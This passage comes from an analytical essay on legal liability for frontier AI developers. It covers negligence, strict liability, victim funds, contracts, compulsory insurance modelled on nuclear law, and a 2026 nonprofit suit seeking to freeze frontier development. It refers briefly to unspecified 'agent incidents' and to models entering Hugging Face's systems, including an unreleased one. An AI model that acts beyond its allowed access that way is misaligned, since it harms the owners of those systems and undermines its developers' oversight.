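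Even without immunity, developers also get some credit for good practice. Failing to follow industry safety standards is strong evidence of negligence, though following them doesn't guarantee that a developer will win in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owners careless for not carrying a working radio, even though most tugs didn't have one. A court could similarly require an AI developer to take more precautions than its rivals take.

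Haykel's remaining option is a fund that pays victims without deciding who was at fault. The best-known American example covers vaccine injuries. Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits probably drove some vaccines off the market, and cites research suggesting that the supply recovered after Congress shielded the manufacturers. Such a fund pays people quickly, but it makes developers more careful only if their contributions rise with the danger of their models, which someone has to measure.

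Ball would prefer to replace many lawsuits with contracts that AI systems negotiate for each customer. A florist might get generous cover from the developer, and a hospital much less. In return, the developer would be shielded against injury suits. Ball quotes Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, who called legal infrastructure perhaps the "one biggest rate limiter" on AI's power. ChatGPT's growth under unsettled law gives that prediction little support so far.

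A reader of Ball's essay objected that an injured bystander has no contract with anyone. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, for example, had no contract with Tesla. Ball would let contracts include payments to third parties, but neither the developer nor its customer has much reason to offer them unless the law requires it. Private pilots became more careful when they lost the right to sue, but they were flying the planes, and a florist has much less control over what an AI agent does. Ball accepts that contracts wouldn't work for catastrophes.

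Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues in AI Frontiers that it is too early to rely on liability because norms are still forming, judges lack technical knowledge, and dozens of different state laws would hurt small developers most. He wanted Congress to override state rules. The House passed a ten-year ban on many state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

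Weil answers that strict liability sets no procedures that could differ from state to state, because the developer pays for the harm. That is only partly right, since states could still differ on damages and on which models they cover. The drone industry's fight over trespass law also suggests some caution about calls for uniform rules, since the industry rejected a clear rule that would have cost it more. Waiting also has consequences, because companies released robotaxis, delivery drones and chatbots while the law was unsettled, and people they injured had to sue under whatever rules existed.

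### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Legislators could require frontier developers to buy insurance before releasing a model. That would guarantee victims some money even if the developer went bankrupt, and give insurers a reason to inspect the developer's safety work. A lack of insurance would also block a release, which it rarely does for AI products now.

Insurance to meet a $10 billion requirement would be hard to find. That sum is more than 30 times OpenAI's reported cover, so the requirement might amount to a ban unless developers pooled their money or the government backed them.

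The United States did something like this for nuclear power. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bring unlimited claims, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today each operator must buy the insurance available, and all operators must contribute if an accident at any reactor costs more than that insurance covers. The law caps their combined liability at about $16 billion. This is one of the clearest cases of liability holding back a technology, and the main obstacle was the size of the possible claims.

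Kierans and colleagues want a federal body to certify AI developers' safety practices and reward certified developers with a cap on liability. They also point out that nuclear operators stay liable for what third parties do if poor security made it possible. A similar rule for AI would cover harm done with stolen model weights. But victims or taxpayers would bear any damage above the cap. Nuclear operators also need a licence and face regular inspections, so we can't tell from the American record what compulsory insurance would achieve without those controls.

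Japan's experience is less encouraging. Its law made nuclear operators strictly liable without limit and required 120 billion yen of cover per site. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, compensation passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times that amount, and the government took control of the plant's operator to keep it from failing. Kierans and colleagues cite research showing that Japan's nuclear governance had encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts about safety. One accident can't show how many others strict liability prevented, but unlimited liability did not make this operator careful enough.

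### Testing the proposals against the record

Companies working with earlier technologies avoided rules by moving, reclassifying products or leaving others with the loss. A liability rule also has to deal with developers that can't pay and with harm that no payment can undo.

| Proposal | Can developers avoid it? | Harm larger than the developer's assets | Check before release | Useful activity at risk |
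|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence with an inference from malfunction | Hard to avoid, but contracts can shift the cost | Weak incentive | None | Little |
| Strict liability | Hard to avoid | Weaker still, without near-miss damages | None | Models that answer risky but useful questions |
| Catastrophe bill | By training below the computing threshold | Weak incentive | None | Open-weight releases |
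| Product bill | Hard to avoid | Weak incentive | None, though poor testing counts against the developer | Hosting and distribution |
| Immunity for audits | Developers can decline it | None beyond the audit | As strong as the audit | Little |
| Contracts instead of lawsuits | Bystanders may get nothing | None | None | Little |
| Waiting | Existing law only | Weak incentive | None | Little |
| Compulsory insurance | By releasing from abroad | Covered up to the policy limit | The insurer's inspection | Any release that insurers refuse |

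Moving to another state wouldn't help a developer much against any of the liability rules. Uber could escape California's permit rule by trucking its cars to another state, because the rule applied only to cars on California's roads. Under the product bill, a state's law applies if the harm happens there, even if the developer has moved elsewhere. A developer could still keep its model out of a state that passed a harsh law. That would be expensive in California and much cheaper in Rhode Island, so a small state acting alone might lose access to some products without making them safer. It may also be impossible to enforce an American judgment against a foreign developer that puts a model's weights online.

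The definitions determine whether a developer can avoid a rule by changing the form of its model. The catastrophe bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer could stop just short of that. The product bill applies based on what the model can do, which is harder to avoid but easier to dispute in court. Although developers can't make customers sign indemnities, neither bill can stop them from passing on the cost through higher prices, as in the economic models.

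The catastrophe bill also works best for the smallest disasters it covers. The Key Largo jury put the losses from one death at about $59 million before it divided the blame. At that value, 100 deaths would cost a developer $5.9 billion, which the largest developers could pay and would want to avoid. Anthropic's $131 billion would run out at about 2,200 deaths. Any further deaths would cost the company nothing more, and a pandemic could kill millions.

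Only two of the proposals, immunity in return for audits and compulsory insurance, involve anyone checking a model before its release. They depend on competent auditors and willing insurers, and such insurers are hard to find. The evidence from cars supports Ramakrishnan here, since regulators could act before anyone was hurt, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving. Lawsuits would still be useful, because California's regulators can see the cars on the road, whereas an AI regulator that knows less than the developers could approve a dangerous model, and its victims would need a way to seek compensation.

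### Where the comparisons fail

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so statistical methods that worked for thousands of medical devices won't work here, because one executive's decision could look like the effect of a law. Having so few developers also makes the supplier problem worse. If a few of them refused to serve hospitals, as the polymer companies refused to serve implant makers, hospitals would have few alternatives.

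Frontier models also change much faster than the products in those studies. The Raine family blames a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. By July 2026 the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, and the case had not reached a verdict. Developers may learn little from a ruling on the old model about what reasonable care requires for newer ones.

AI harms also differ from car crashes, which are frequent and visible enough for insurers to learn from. AI harm can be much more diffuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention election interference, which damages a whole society but rarely gives one person a claim worth bringing. At the other extreme, insurers would have no useful series of earlier claims to learn from before an engineered pandemic.

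OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone at once, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't withdraw the copies. The liability it faces afterwards can only compensate people or make it more careful next time. The catastrophe bill's five years of liability would probably push some developers to keep their models closed. That would hinder outside researchers who use open models to study safety, but liability is meant to encourage this kind of redesign if a model is dangerous enough.

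The most important difference is that frontier AI can do harm before anyone deploys it. The launch dates in the record of cars, drones and chatbots all mark when the public was first exposed to the product. The models that entered Hugging Face's systems included one that OpenAI hadn't released. A liability rule that only delayed public launches could leave developers using their most capable models internally for longer, with less outside scrutiny. Negligence law covers the period before release, but product liability may not.

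### The suit to stop development

The four nonprofits that listed the agent incidents sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, Swenson reports. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek a court order ending an unlawful or unfair business practice, but not damages. The practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled, and no defendant had responded, when that report appeared.

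The nonprofits are asking a court to act before a catastrophe, which compensation can't do. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property. In 2023 California's highest court accepted that an organisation can qualify if it had to spend its own resources responding to the practice, so the nonprofits have a way to meet that requirement. It is harder to say which existing law the companies break by developing a model, because development is so lightly regulated.

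Even if the lawsuit succeeded, the court order would cover only five companies, and others could carry on. The judge would also have to decide, without technical staff or standards to apply, what counts as a new model and when it was safe enough to continue. Those decisions are a regulator's job, so a court order would be a poor substitute for a permit rule.

The plaintiffs' best evidence comes largely from the companies, whose executives have warned that the technology could cause catastrophic harm. Developers that spoke openly about the dangers now find their warnings in a complaint that could shut down their main business, so their lawyers have good reason to advise them to say less. Ramakrishnan worries about this effect.
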